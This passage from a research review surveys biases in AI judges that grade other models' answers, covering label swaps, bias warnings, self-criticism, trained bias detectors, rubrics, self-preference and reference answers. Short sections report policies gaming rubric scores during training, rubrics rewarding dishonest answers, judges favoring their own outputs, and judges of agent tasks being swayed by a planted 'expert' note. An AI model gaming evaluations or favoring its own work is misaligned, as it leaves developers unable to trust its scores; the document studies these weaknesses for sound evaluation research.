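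The TrustSwap test exchanges the "high" and "low" labels on the evidence for 1,584 claims and leaves every text and source name unchanged. The model classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or insufficient. Confidence and search requests moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But in the main test, the swap also changed 7.6% of confident verdicts for Qwen3-4B, 10.5% for Qwen3-8B and 20.3% for Veri-R1, a model already trained for fact-checking.

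Most of these changes were to or from "insufficient evidence", and some developers might accept such changes when trust in the sources falls. Between 13% and 40% were reversals from "supports" to "refutes" or the other way around. These are harder to defend, especially when the swap lowers trust in all the sources together, so that there is no reason to believe one over another.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the larger model worse. Su and colleagues trained it to give correct verdicts, using a reward that did not involve source labels, and the share of changed verdicts rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. Stating the intended rule in the prompt also raised the rate in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, mostly because the prompt included advice against committing to a verdict on low-trust evidence alone.

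The researchers then trained on two versions of each claim, one with the original labels and one with the labels swapped, with the same correct verdict for both. For the 4B model, this lowered the share of changed verdicts in the main test from 8.9% to 7.8%, a 13% reduction. Four of the six combinations of dataset and prompt showed significant reductions, ranging from 7% to 35%. Accuracy did not fall, and the model still adjusted its confidence to the labels. The benefit also extended to a test without labels, a format the model had not seen in training.

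The improvement came entirely from fewer changes to or from "insufficient evidence", while the rate of outright reversals stayed the same. Training the 8B model on swaps had no detectable effect. 14.7% of its confident verdicts changed with the labels, compared with 15.0% after ordinary training. Su and colleagues used only 311 training claims and 25 training steps, and a learning rate four times lower for the larger model, so a longer run might do better. Their data also made the training less effective, because every claim with a low-trust source happened to be false.

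## Can a judge be told to ignore a cue?

Swapping doesn't remove a preference for citations or bold type. A simple alternative is to name the cue in the judge's prompt, which researchers call bias-aware prompting. A critic can also check the finished verdict for signs of bias, after which the judge reconsiders. The critic may be the judge itself or a separate model trained to detect bias. None of these methods changes the judge's weights, unlike the training on altered pairs that Zhou and colleagues propose.

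### Warnings and self-criticism

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, compared a warning, self-criticism and a trained detector on three judges and seven cues, with 500 items per cue. They reused existing tests for length, answer order, majority claims and emotional tone. For the other three, they had Llama 3.3-70B add fabricated citations, a confident tone or textbook formatting to wrong answers, and make correct answers plainer or more hesitant. The baseline prompt already told the judge to avoid "any potential bias", so the comparison shows what an evaluator gains by naming a specific bias.

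In the warning about authority, for example, the judge reads that judges tend to favor answers with academic sources, that fake citations don't make an answer more correct, and that a casual or unsure answer may still be right. In self-criticism, the judge gets its own verdict back with a definition of the bias, reasons step by step about whether the verdict shows it, and concludes yes or no. It then chooses again with this analysis in view.

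The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with Claude Opus 4.6 before the slash and the open model Gemma 4 26B after it. For answer order, it gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped.

| Cue | Baseline | Warning | Self-criticism | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | 78.8 / 51.0 | 90.6 / 74.8 | 84.4 / 65.6 | 81.2 / 61.8 |
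| Emotional tone | 86.4 / 78.9 | 90.8 / 81.2 | 89.8 / 82.5 | 87.6 / 82.3 |
| Answer order | 87.4 / 83.7 | 85.6 / 86.4 | 91.8 / 87.8 | 82.0 / 60.4 |
| Length | 94.0 / 76.4 | 95.2 / 75.4 | 98.6 / 91.6 | 97.8 / 89.4 |
| Majority claims | 95.4 / 90.2 | 96.8 / 95.8 | 97.4 / 96.2 | 96.4 / 92.6 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 91.2 | 96.8 / 90.8 | 98.4 / 95.6 | 95.0 / 88.6 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 / 92.8 | 99.0 / 96.4 | 99.4 / 96.2 | 99.0 / 91.6 |

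Warnings worked best against fabricated authority. On that test, the warning fixed 62 of Claude's 106 errors and introduced 3 new ones, reducing the total by 56%. The share of bias removed may differ, because Claude may have made some of the 106 errors even without any citation. If 20 of them were ordinary mistakes that the warning didn't affect, it would have removed 69% of the bias.

Self-criticism fixed only 28 of the 106 errors, though it didn't spoil any correct verdicts. One error it missed was on a question about what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The correct answer hesitantly denies any link between the MMR vaccine and autism, while the wrong one states that Wakefield documented a link. Claude recognized in its critique that the paper was fraudulent, but concluded that the judge had picked the wrong answer because it was relevant to the question, not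 because it sounded authoritative, so the verdict stood. The critic's instructions to answer "no" in ambiguous cases also encourage this leniency.

On the length test, self-criticism did much better than the warning, especially with Gemma. The correct answer is a bare number, while the wrong one comes with a short paragraph of working, so the judge has to solve a math problem to know which is right. A critique may help just by giving the judge another chance to solve it.

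Yin and colleagues partly controlled for this with a variant in which Claude looked for "any systematic bias" without being told which one. This generic critique worked as well as one that named the bias for answer order and emotional tone. It gained only 0.8 points on length, compared with 4.6 for the named version, and 2.0 on authority, compared with 5.6. Giving the critic definitions of all seven biases recovered most of the difference, which is useful when an evaluator doesn't know what to look for.

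Self-criticism improved scores in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and cue. The warning improved scores in 13, left one unchanged and lowered seven. All three judges' formatting scores fell when the prompt warned them about formatting, but only by two to four answers out of 500. Changes that small mean little, because Claude's answer-order score with self-criticism varies between 91.2% and 92.6% across Yin and colleagues' experiments.

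### The trained detector

*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the detector in the last column, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector. The researchers used two versions of each question, one with a cue and one without, and labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it. A larger "teacher" model read the version with the cue, the verdict, the type of bias and the judge's name, and wrote an analysis ending in "yes" or "no". The researchers kept about 1,670 analyses that reached the correct label and used them to fine-tune small reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

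If the finished detector finds no bias, the judge keeps its verdict. Otherwise, the judge reads the detector's analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a set limit. The 8-billion-parameter version takes about 1.5 seconds per item.

This version raised the average accuracy of eight judges from 2024 by 37 points on the length test, 10 on majority claims and 8.5 on emotional tone. On the length test, the small Llama-3.1-8B rose from 20% to 92%. But this is the same test that pairs a bare number with a paragraph of working, and the detector's analysis compares the two answers, so it may simply show a weak judge which number is right. On pairs taken from two existing benchmarks, the same detector raised average accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version raised it by 5 to 11.

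Yin and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version of the detector with their three newer judges. On the three cues it had not seen in training, the detector lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations of judge and cue, left one unchanged and raised accuracy only for fabricated authority. It helped every judge on three of the four biases it was trained on. The fourth was answer order, and there it made all three judges less consistent when the answers were swapped. Gemma's consistency fell by 23 points.

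The critic's prompt was the same in both cases, so the poor results come from the detector, not from using a second opinion. Judges also differ in how they respond to a second opinion. Yang, Bao and colleagues found that larger models such as GPT-4o were more likely to keep a verdict the detector had flagged. Smaller commercial models were the most likely to be wrong when they kept a flagged verdict.

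They also trained a detector on the "yes" and "no" labels without the written analyses. It did well on the ordinary test questions, but its accuracy fell to zero when they changed the length test so that the longer answer was always correct. It had apparently learned to treat choosing the longer answer as a sign of bias. The detector trained on written analyses passed this test.

### Ignoring a cue or distrusting it

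A warning could have the same flaw, and most of the tests by Yin and colleagues would not detect it. Apart from answer order, their cues always favor the wrong answer, so a judge that responds to the warning by rejecting every answer with a citation would score higher, just like one that learns to ignore citations. Claude lost three correct verdicts when given the warning, but this doesn't show whether the warning has this flaw, because none of the correct answers had fabricated citations for Claude to distrust.

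*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could run code and inspect the results as they assessed whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving a database or fixing a bug. The researchers first recorded each judge's verdict, then repeated the task with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reached the opposite conclusion. The note was therefore correct only when the judge's first verdict had been wrong.

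The note turned 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts wrong and 30% of its wrong verdicts right. Adding one line to the prompt, which warned that prior reviews may be unreliable and told the judge to rely on the evidence, cut these figures to 5% and 12%. The warning therefore prevented most of the new errors, but also most of the corrections. With notes like these, it raises overall accuracy only if the judge is right more than about 58% of the time before seeing a note.

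Brown and colleagues estimate that only a third of the helpful changes came from better investigation, which means much of the lost help was luck. But they wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, and they expect a more general warning to work less well.

The researchers added a second call that reviewed failing grades and overturned any that didn't cite a specific observed failure, but harmful changes fell only from 18% to 16%. In about two-thirds of Sonnet's harmful changes, the judge had investigated properly and stated the right conclusion before siding with the supposed expert, so more evidence would not have helped.

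Self-criticism can also miss a bias because a judge's stated reasons may not mention the cue that swayed it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations and its choices still shifted by 32 points, so noticing a cue is evidently not enough to remove its effect.

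Some warnings fail. Yang, Bao and colleagues tested a warning against each of the four biases they studied on Llama 3.1-70B, and the results ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of 2.4 points. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked judges to score texts from 0 to 5 and included a random low score, presented as the result of an earlier evaluation. This lowered the scores from seven of eight models, by an average of 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

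Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on one combination of model and task. A warning to disregard the earlier score didn't reduce the effect, and neither did step-by-step reasoning, which had helped Claude Sonnet 4 in Soumik's comparison. The warning did improve accuracy in a separate test on a company's classification data, so they recommend checking any such fix on the intended model and task.

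Warning a judge about a bias can even strengthen that bias. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey found that judges from around 2025 tended to prefer the second of two answers. Telling them to avoid position bias increased this preference by more than 5 points when the answers were labeled "(A)" and "(B)", but the effect differed with other labels.

Whether warnings or self-criticism works better also varies. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that self-reflection helped more on factual questions and targeted warnings more on questions of human preference. But the warning worked better in Yin and colleagues' authority test, which consists of factual questions.

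### TraceJudgeBench

A warning that removes a bias may also stop the judge from noticing real differences in quality. Zhao and colleagues built TraceJudgeBench to measure both effects for citations. In its simplest pairs, the two answers have the same content, but one adds source titles, citation markers or quoted evidence, so the right verdict is a tie.

Without a warning, GPT-5.5 picked the cited version in 85.8% of comparisons on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Length doesn't explain GPT-5.5's preference, because when the researchers added only padding, it preferred the shorter version 99.5% of the time. When they added only source titles, it preferred the longer version 58.8% of the time.

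In other pairs, the answers really do differ in quality. Both reach the same correct conclusion, but the one with citations supports it less well. For example, one question asks where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled, and both answers say Coahuila, Mexico. The plain answer explains that these descendants are the Mascogos, who live in Coahuila. The answer with citations leaves out the connection between the two groups.

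Two people compared the answers without knowing which one was supposed to win. Both preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 pairs with a missing step like this, which Zhao and colleagues call moderate gaps. In another 100 pairs, where the plain answer was only slightly more specific, both preferred it just once, and they mostly called the pairs ties.

The judges received instructions of five strengths:

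- **Level 0:** choose the better answer, or a tie if they are equally good.
- **Level 1:** don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited or sourced.
- **Level 2:** ignore citation format, source labels, length and polish unless they add something necessary.
- **Level 3:** judge correctness first, then use the completeness of the support or reasoning to break ties.
- **Level 4:** call a tie if both final answers are correct, even if their support or reasoning differs.

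On the pairs with slight differences, GPT-5.5 picked the worse, cited answer 50.5% of the time at level 0, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10%. At level 1, the mildest warning, all three rates fell to zero.

The next table shows how often the judge picked the better answer on the moderate gaps as the instructions became stronger, as a percentage of comparisons. Nearly all the rest were ties. The last column shows a two-step repair described below.

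| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Two-step repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 2 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 97.5 | 91 | 71.5 | 11 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 79 | 15 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 90 | 25.5 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 99.5 | 97 | 43 | 52 | 96.5 |

GPT-5.5 fell to 2% at level 4, where the instruction explicitly told it to call these pairs ties. Zhao and colleagues included that level as a stress test and don't recommend it. The losses at levels 2 and 3 are more worrying, because those prompts resemble ordinary evaluation instructions and still allow the judge to reward better support. GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing at those levels, but Claude and DeepSeek had already begun to lose distinctions at level 2, and Gemma fell from 97% to 43% between levels 2 and 3.

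These extra ties were only slightly better than chance at picking out the pairs that people found close. The human verdicts included ties on 9 of the 100 moderate pairs. At level 3, Claude called a tie in at least one order on 42 pairs, and only about 12% of those were pairs that people had also found close. Choosing 42 pairs at random would have given about 9%.

The loss also depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues built another 50 answer pairs from FinQA, a set of financial questions. In each pair, the worse answer skips a step in the calculation. With the level 3 prompt, Claude picked the better answer 94% of the time, but DeepSeek did so only 46% of the time. Rewording the prompts for levels 2 and 3 changed Claude's results by no more than 3 points, unless the new wording required a tie whenever the final answers matched.

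An evaluator who checks only for obvious mistakes would miss this problem, because the three commercial judges still picked the correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time in the reported tests.

A judge's failure to distinguish between answers matters most when a developer uses it to pick the best of several, because tied scores give no reason to choose one over another. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of pairs tied. When it compared the answers directly, ties fell to 3.9%. On pairs that had received equal scores despite a real difference, the direct comparison was 78.5% accurate. Direct comparison can recover a lot of information, but it can also let a cue decide a close case.

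### Removing the citations before judging

The two-step repair, called TRACE, removes the cue instead of telling the judge to ignore it. In the first call, a model turns both answers into records with fixed fields for the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing or weakened support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The records omit source titles, citation markers and layout. In the second call, the judge compares the two records without seeing the original answers.

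With this method, the five judges picked the better answer in 96.5 to 100% of the moderate-gap comparisons and never picked the worse one. When Zhao and colleagues tested HotpotQA pairs with identical content, the three commercial judges called every pair a tie. An earlier version of the method kept only what was needed to judge correctness, and could remove differences in how well the answers were supported along with the citations.

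TRACE can also change how systems rank. Zhao and colleagues compared two versions of a question-answering system that differed only in whether they displayed citations. Under the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited version in 371 of 400 comparisons and rated the rest as ties. With TRACE, it rated all 400 as ties. A prompt that put correctness first produced 398 ties, but prompts of this kind also made some judges overlook moderate gaps.

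The repair costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices. For some uses, a mild warning may be better value. With the level 1 warning, which needs only a single call, the five judges also picked the better answer in 96.5 to 100% of moderate-gap comparisons. It is unclear whether level 1 is strong enough for answers with identical content, where the preference for citations was largest. Zhao and colleagues report results on those pairs only for plain prompts, strict prompts and the repair.

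Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to the repair itself. The first step has to record "missing or weakened support", and on the moderate gaps, missing support is what makes one answer worse. The first step may therefore do much of the grading before the judge sees the records. It could also overlook a fact or wrongly report something as missing, and the judge could not notice because it never sees the original answers. A fairer test of the second step would have the first step list only what each answer contains and leave the judge to work out what is missing.

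## Do rubrics and checklists reduce the influence of style?

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of criteria, which should focus the judge on an answer's content. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. An analytic rubric has a separate score for each dimension, such as accuracy or completeness. An atomic rubric, or checklist, has only yes/no questions.

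People can write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, or a language model can write a new set for every question. The judge then checks each criterion in a separate call, or all of them in one call. A formula combines the verdicts, for example by taking the share of criteria met, giving some criteria more weight, or failing any answer that misses a single criterion.

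### A polished answer on a checklist

Suppose a customer asks a rail company's chatbot how late a ticket can be canceled, what the fee is, and how the company pays the refund. Answer A has headings, bold type and a friendly opening, but leaves out the fee. Answer B gives all three facts in two plain sentences. A judge biased toward formatting may well pick A in an overall comparison. If the judge instead answers one yes/no question per fact, B scores 3 and A scores 2.

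| Criterion | A (polished) | B (plain) |
|---|---|---|
| States the deadline | yes | yes |
| States the fee | no | yes |
| Says how the company pays the refund | yes | yes |
| Is clear and professional | yes | no |
| Is well organized | yes | no |

The last two criteria reverse the result, so A wins 4 to 3. Both are so vague that the judge's taste in formatting can decide them, while A loses only one point for the missing fee.

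*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, a question whose answer is Canberra. One criterion is correctness and the other two concern style. A wrong answer in the right style meets two of the three criteria, so it scores higher than a plain "Canberra", which meets only one.

Reading a rubric is a poor way to find bad criteria. Yang, Pan and colleagues had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks, then asked two other models which version was better. One of them, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, picked the better rubric in only 15 to 36% of cases when it read the rubrics themselves, but in 65 to 77% when it compared answers written to satisfy each version.

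The researchers also test whether each criterion is necessary. A model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edits the answer just enough to meet it. If the edit doesn't improve the answer, the researchers drop the criterion. For a question about which of three numbers is prime, this removes the requirement to check the options "in at least two separate reasoning steps", since one good step is enough. But a model also judges whether the edit improves the answer, so a model biased toward bold type could still approve a criterion that requires it.

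*From Structure to Validity* (2026) uses a simpler screen, prompting a model to judge whether a criterion is concrete, unambiguous and limited to one requirement, and whether it concerns only format.

### Recursive rubric decomposition

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, use a model to make criteria more specific. The model reads the question and eight sample answers, then proposes criteria. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, it might split "explains the refund" into "names the payment method" and "says how many days it takes".

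One filter then discards any criterion that favors answers from the weak model Llama3-8B over answers from GPT-4o, and another discards criteria that overlap with existing ones. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On the benchmark JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

Related criteria can still count the same virtue twice, so the best version of the method sets the weights to

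w = Σ^(−1/2) · 1,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's verdicts and 1 is a vector of ones. If all criteria vary equally, two with a correlation of 0.8 get a weight of about 0.75 each, compared with 1 for an unrelated criterion. In the rail example, the two style criteria would then add 1.5 points to A's score instead of 2. A would still win, by 3.5 to 3.

The filter for misaligned criteria may also miss criteria that reward polish. If GPT-4o's answers are more polished than Llama's, such a criterion favors GPT-4o's answers, as the filter requires.

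The next table shows the accuracy of two judges in percent, with JudgeBench before the slash and PPE after it. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and code, and PPE has about 10,200 pairs with human preferences.

| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 / 67.1 | 57.4 / 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 / 55.2 | 41.5 / 56.7 |
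| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8 / 64.7 | 56.0 / 65.9 |
| Recursive decomposition, weighted as above | 73.3 / 73.7 | 64.8 / 70.9 |

Recursive decomposition raised accuracy by 4 to 18 points, but rubrics written from the question alone lowered it by 10 to 16 points, so a carelessly generated rubric can be much worse than none.

The largest gain, 17.7 points for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, depends heavily on the sample answers, half of which came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, accuracy was 62.3%, and the gain shrank by about 11 points. JudgeBench questions have correct solutions, and the rubric writer may simply have learned them from Gemini's samples.

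These gains are in accuracy, and neither benchmark changes a cue while keeping quality fixed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from a weaker influence of style. PPE's human voters may also like polished answers, in which case a judge could agree with them more by favoring polish too. Simple rubrics have a smaller effect. The five-criterion rubric in Soumik's comparison changed agreement on MT-Bench by about 2 points at most.

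### Length

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested directly for length bias. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers against the official scoring standards.

Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and earned almost the same share of full marks, 0.875 against 0.868. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded coverage of the criteria, which usually takes more words.

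That is plausible, although with only two model families, a length bonus for Sonnet could be hiding a difference in quality. The comparison also has no rubric-free baseline, so it can't show that the rubric removed a bias. The separate criteria may not be responsible, since the judges were just as reliable when Lin deleted those criteria and kept the official answers.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that human scores had a correlation of 0.71 with essay length, while the models' scores were less correlated with length. The models' main bias was a general tendency to score too strictly or too leniently.

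### Self-preference on objective criteria

A judge should have little room to favor its own answers when every item on a checklist can be checked objectively. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by having 12 models each judge the answers of all 12. A program could verify every criterion. The criteria were requirements such as "no commas" in the benchmark IFEval and hidden tests of code in LiveCodeBench.

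The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated

ratio = (share wrongly passed in the judge's own answers) ÷ (share wrongly passed in unrelated models' answers).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30) were significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was higher, at 1.47, but too uncertain to be significant. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20.

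Some of this may be error rather than bias. A model that writes a bug because it misunderstood the problem will probably miss the same bug when it judges the code. Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how hard all 12 judges found it to assess, and GPT-5's ratio was still 7 to 15 in the three hardest groups. But average difficulty doesn't capture a misunderstanding that only one model has.

On IFEval, they also gave judges the same criteria in different formats. Self-preference was significantly worse when the judge compared two answers than when it used a checklist. Asking for a single score worked about as well as the checklist, so the benefit seems to come from judging answers one at a time rather than from splitting the verdict into criteria. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference further but did not eliminate it.

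The criteria in HealthBench are more subjective. After adjusting for general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a majority vote of five judges did, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy, perhaps because vaguer criteria leave more room for taste.

### The order of score options and criteria

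A rubric that describes each possible score turns scoring into a multiple-choice question, so the order of the options can sway the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* measured this effect in six open models on four datasets. Each judge scored every text ten times on a five-point scale, with each score appearing in each position equally often. A judge with no position bias would pick each position 20% of the time.

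On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the option listed first 11.5% of the time and the one listed last 31.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, picking the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Using fewer options does not solve the problem, since five of the six judges had a stronger position bias with two options than with three.

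Averaging over the ten orders cancels the bias but doesn't always bring scores closer to human ratings. Averaging raised the correlation with human ratings significantly in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083, compared with ten runs in one fixed order. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%, whereas repeating the same order ten times gave 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Showing it worked examples of the lowest and highest scores reduced the bias by about a third.

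Permuting the options also changed which of four answers ranked first on 15 to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, because repeated scoring in a fixed order mostly gives whole numbers, which tie easily, while averaging over several orders often gives fractions.

Apart from style, the order of the criteria can also affect scores. When a judge scored several criteria in one call, moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

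### Interference between criteria

When criteria share a call, the content of one can also affect the verdict on another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the verdicts from judging each criterion alone with those from judging the whole list together. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, 88.7% of individual verdicts matched, but every verdict matched for only 36% of answers. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so noise explains few of the mismatches.

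Interference grew with the number of criteria. On a set of research questions scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

Judging each criterion alone keeps the criteria from interfering with each other but needs a separate call for each one. The researchers instead trained judges to assess all the criteria in one call, reasoning about each as they had when judging it alone. On the research questions, Qwen3-8B's share of matching verdicts rose from 77% to 91%. The same training did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench.

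More consistent verdicts were not always better. After training, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts on HealthBench agreed with GPT-4.1's 73.1% of the time, down from 77.3%, while Qwen3-14B's agreement rose by about one percentage point. Even before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it saw all the criteria together than when it saw them one by one. For instruction following, however, *RubricEval* (2026) found that separate calls were more accurate.

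Stronger judges may have less of this problem. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to grade the same checks within shorter and longer checklists. Only 2.1 to 3.5% of the answers changed, about as many as when the model ran the same checklist twice.

### Which criteria make a judge strict?

Asgari and colleagues mainly studied what makes a judge strict. They created 12 imaginary cloud computing systems with known security problems and had three Claude models judge 24 correct and 48 flawed reports about those systems. A report had to pass every check.

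The judges passed 96 to 100% of the correct reports when they used six handwritten checks, but 0 to 4% when they used twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5. Sonnet caught every flawed report with either checklist. The generated checks included requirements that weren't in the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

The content of the rubric therefore mattered far more than which of the three Claude models applied it, but only when the checks were specific. On a general five-point scale where only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The comparison did not include judges from other developers.

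When an answer must pass every check, small error rates compound. If ten checks each independently fail 5% of correct answers, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of correct answers pass all ten. Allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed a generated checklist from 5.6% to 69.4%.

To find the checks responsible, Asgari and colleagues divide each failure equally among the checks that caused it. If three checks fail a report, each gets a third. These shares are Shapley values, a standard way to divide a result among the members of a group. A share counts in a check's favor if the report was flawed and against it if the report was correct. When only one check catches a flawed report, it is called a "unique catch", and deleting that check would let the report pass.

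The calculation also showed why asking a model to improve a rubric can backfire. In one series of four revisions, Opus added so many requirements to the handwritten rubrics that the share of correct reports passing fell from 97% to 6%. Across 12 such series, models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught something no other check did, and only 2 had helped fail a correct report.

A strict rubric can be equally hard on all answers, so strictness alone is not a style bias. But a rubric that rewards advice the user didn't request favors answers with more content. This could bring back a preference for length even if the judge applies each criterion perfectly.

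### Agreement between judges

Judges that use the same rubric often agree, but agreement does not by itself show that the rubric reduced bias. In *Prosa* (2026), Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues had three judges rank 16 models on 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each answer one overall score, the two that differed most put only 7 of the models in the same place. With yes/no criteria, this rose to 14. After the researchers filtered out about a third of the criteria, all three judges agreed on all 16 places.

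With overall scores, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two judges chose GPT-5.2. With the filtered rubrics, all three chose GPT-5.2. The change may have removed Gemini 3 Flash's preference for another Gemini model. But GPT-5.2 also wrote the criteria, so they may favor answers like its own, and any judge that applied them faithfully would reproduce that bias.

The filtering also used the same three judges' verdicts on the same 16 models. It removed criteria that the two top-scoring models failed and the lowest-scoring one passed, and removing such criteria tends to confirm the existing ranking. Malaquias Junior and colleagues did not compare the final ranking with human judgments, so their result shows that the ranking is reproducible but does not show that it is less biased.

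### Training on rubric scores

Training a policy on rubric scores rewards it for satisfying the wording of each criterion, whether or not its answers get better. When Shen and colleagues trained two small models with their decomposed rubrics, the reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama3.1-8B, compared with 10 to 20% for other rubric methods. These gains were measured on the same rubrics used for training, so gaming the rubrics could also have produced them.

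The trained models also improved on two outside benchmarks, including a hard version of HealthBench with criteria written by physicians. This is better evidence, but judges grade those benchmarks with rubrics too. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B gained 12.5 points for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy. Its answers may have become more thorough, or they may just mention more of the items that rubrics tend to include.

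According to Asgari and colleagues, earlier research found that policies can exploit criteria with several parts by satisfying only some of them. Generated rubrics can also reward dishonest answers to unanswerable questions. In the rail example, a judge might mark "states the fee and explains when it applies" as met for an answer that gives only the fee. Splitting the criterion would catch the missing explanation, but a policy could still pass with the wrong fee unless the criterion includes the correct amount or the judge already knows it.

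## Does giving the judge a reference answer help?

A reference answer is a trusted answer to the same question. It can give the judge facts it lacks, such as the rail company's fee. It should also reduce bias, because the judge can compare each answer's content with the reference instead of relying on how convincing the answer looks. For example, the judge can check a wrong fee against the right one even if the answer backs it with an invented citation.

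A judge can compare an answer with a reference in either direction, as the prompts in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) illustrate. It can split the answer into claims and look for each one in the reference, but then an answer that omits a fee stated in the reference would pass. It can also split the reference into claims and check that the answer covers them, but then an answer that adds an invented discount would pass. A third prompt checks in both directions.

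Prompts also differ in how much the judge should defer to the reference. For math problems, *VerifyBench* (2025) instructs the judge to compare only the final results and not to check for itself whether they are correct.

### Including a reference and explaining how to use it

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of these instructions. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair from five human-labeled datasets, covering instruction following, chat and summarization. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. The researchers ran every comparison with the answers in both orders and averaged the accuracy.

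The main prompt, RefEval, describes the reference as effective and factually correct. It tells the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each answer matches it, and disfavor content that goes beyond it. A second prompt, RefMatch, asks which answer is more similar to the reference in both style and meaning.

The table shows average accuracy in percent. LLMBar-Adversarial contains the pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing.

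| Prompt | Reference | All five sets | LLMBar-Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | none | 72.3 | 61.7 |
| Detailed instructions | none | 73.7 | 67.8 |
| Reference merely included | judge's own | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| Reference merely included | GPT-4o's | 74.0 | 66.3 |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o's | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| RefEval | GPT-4o's | 79.1 | 74.9 |

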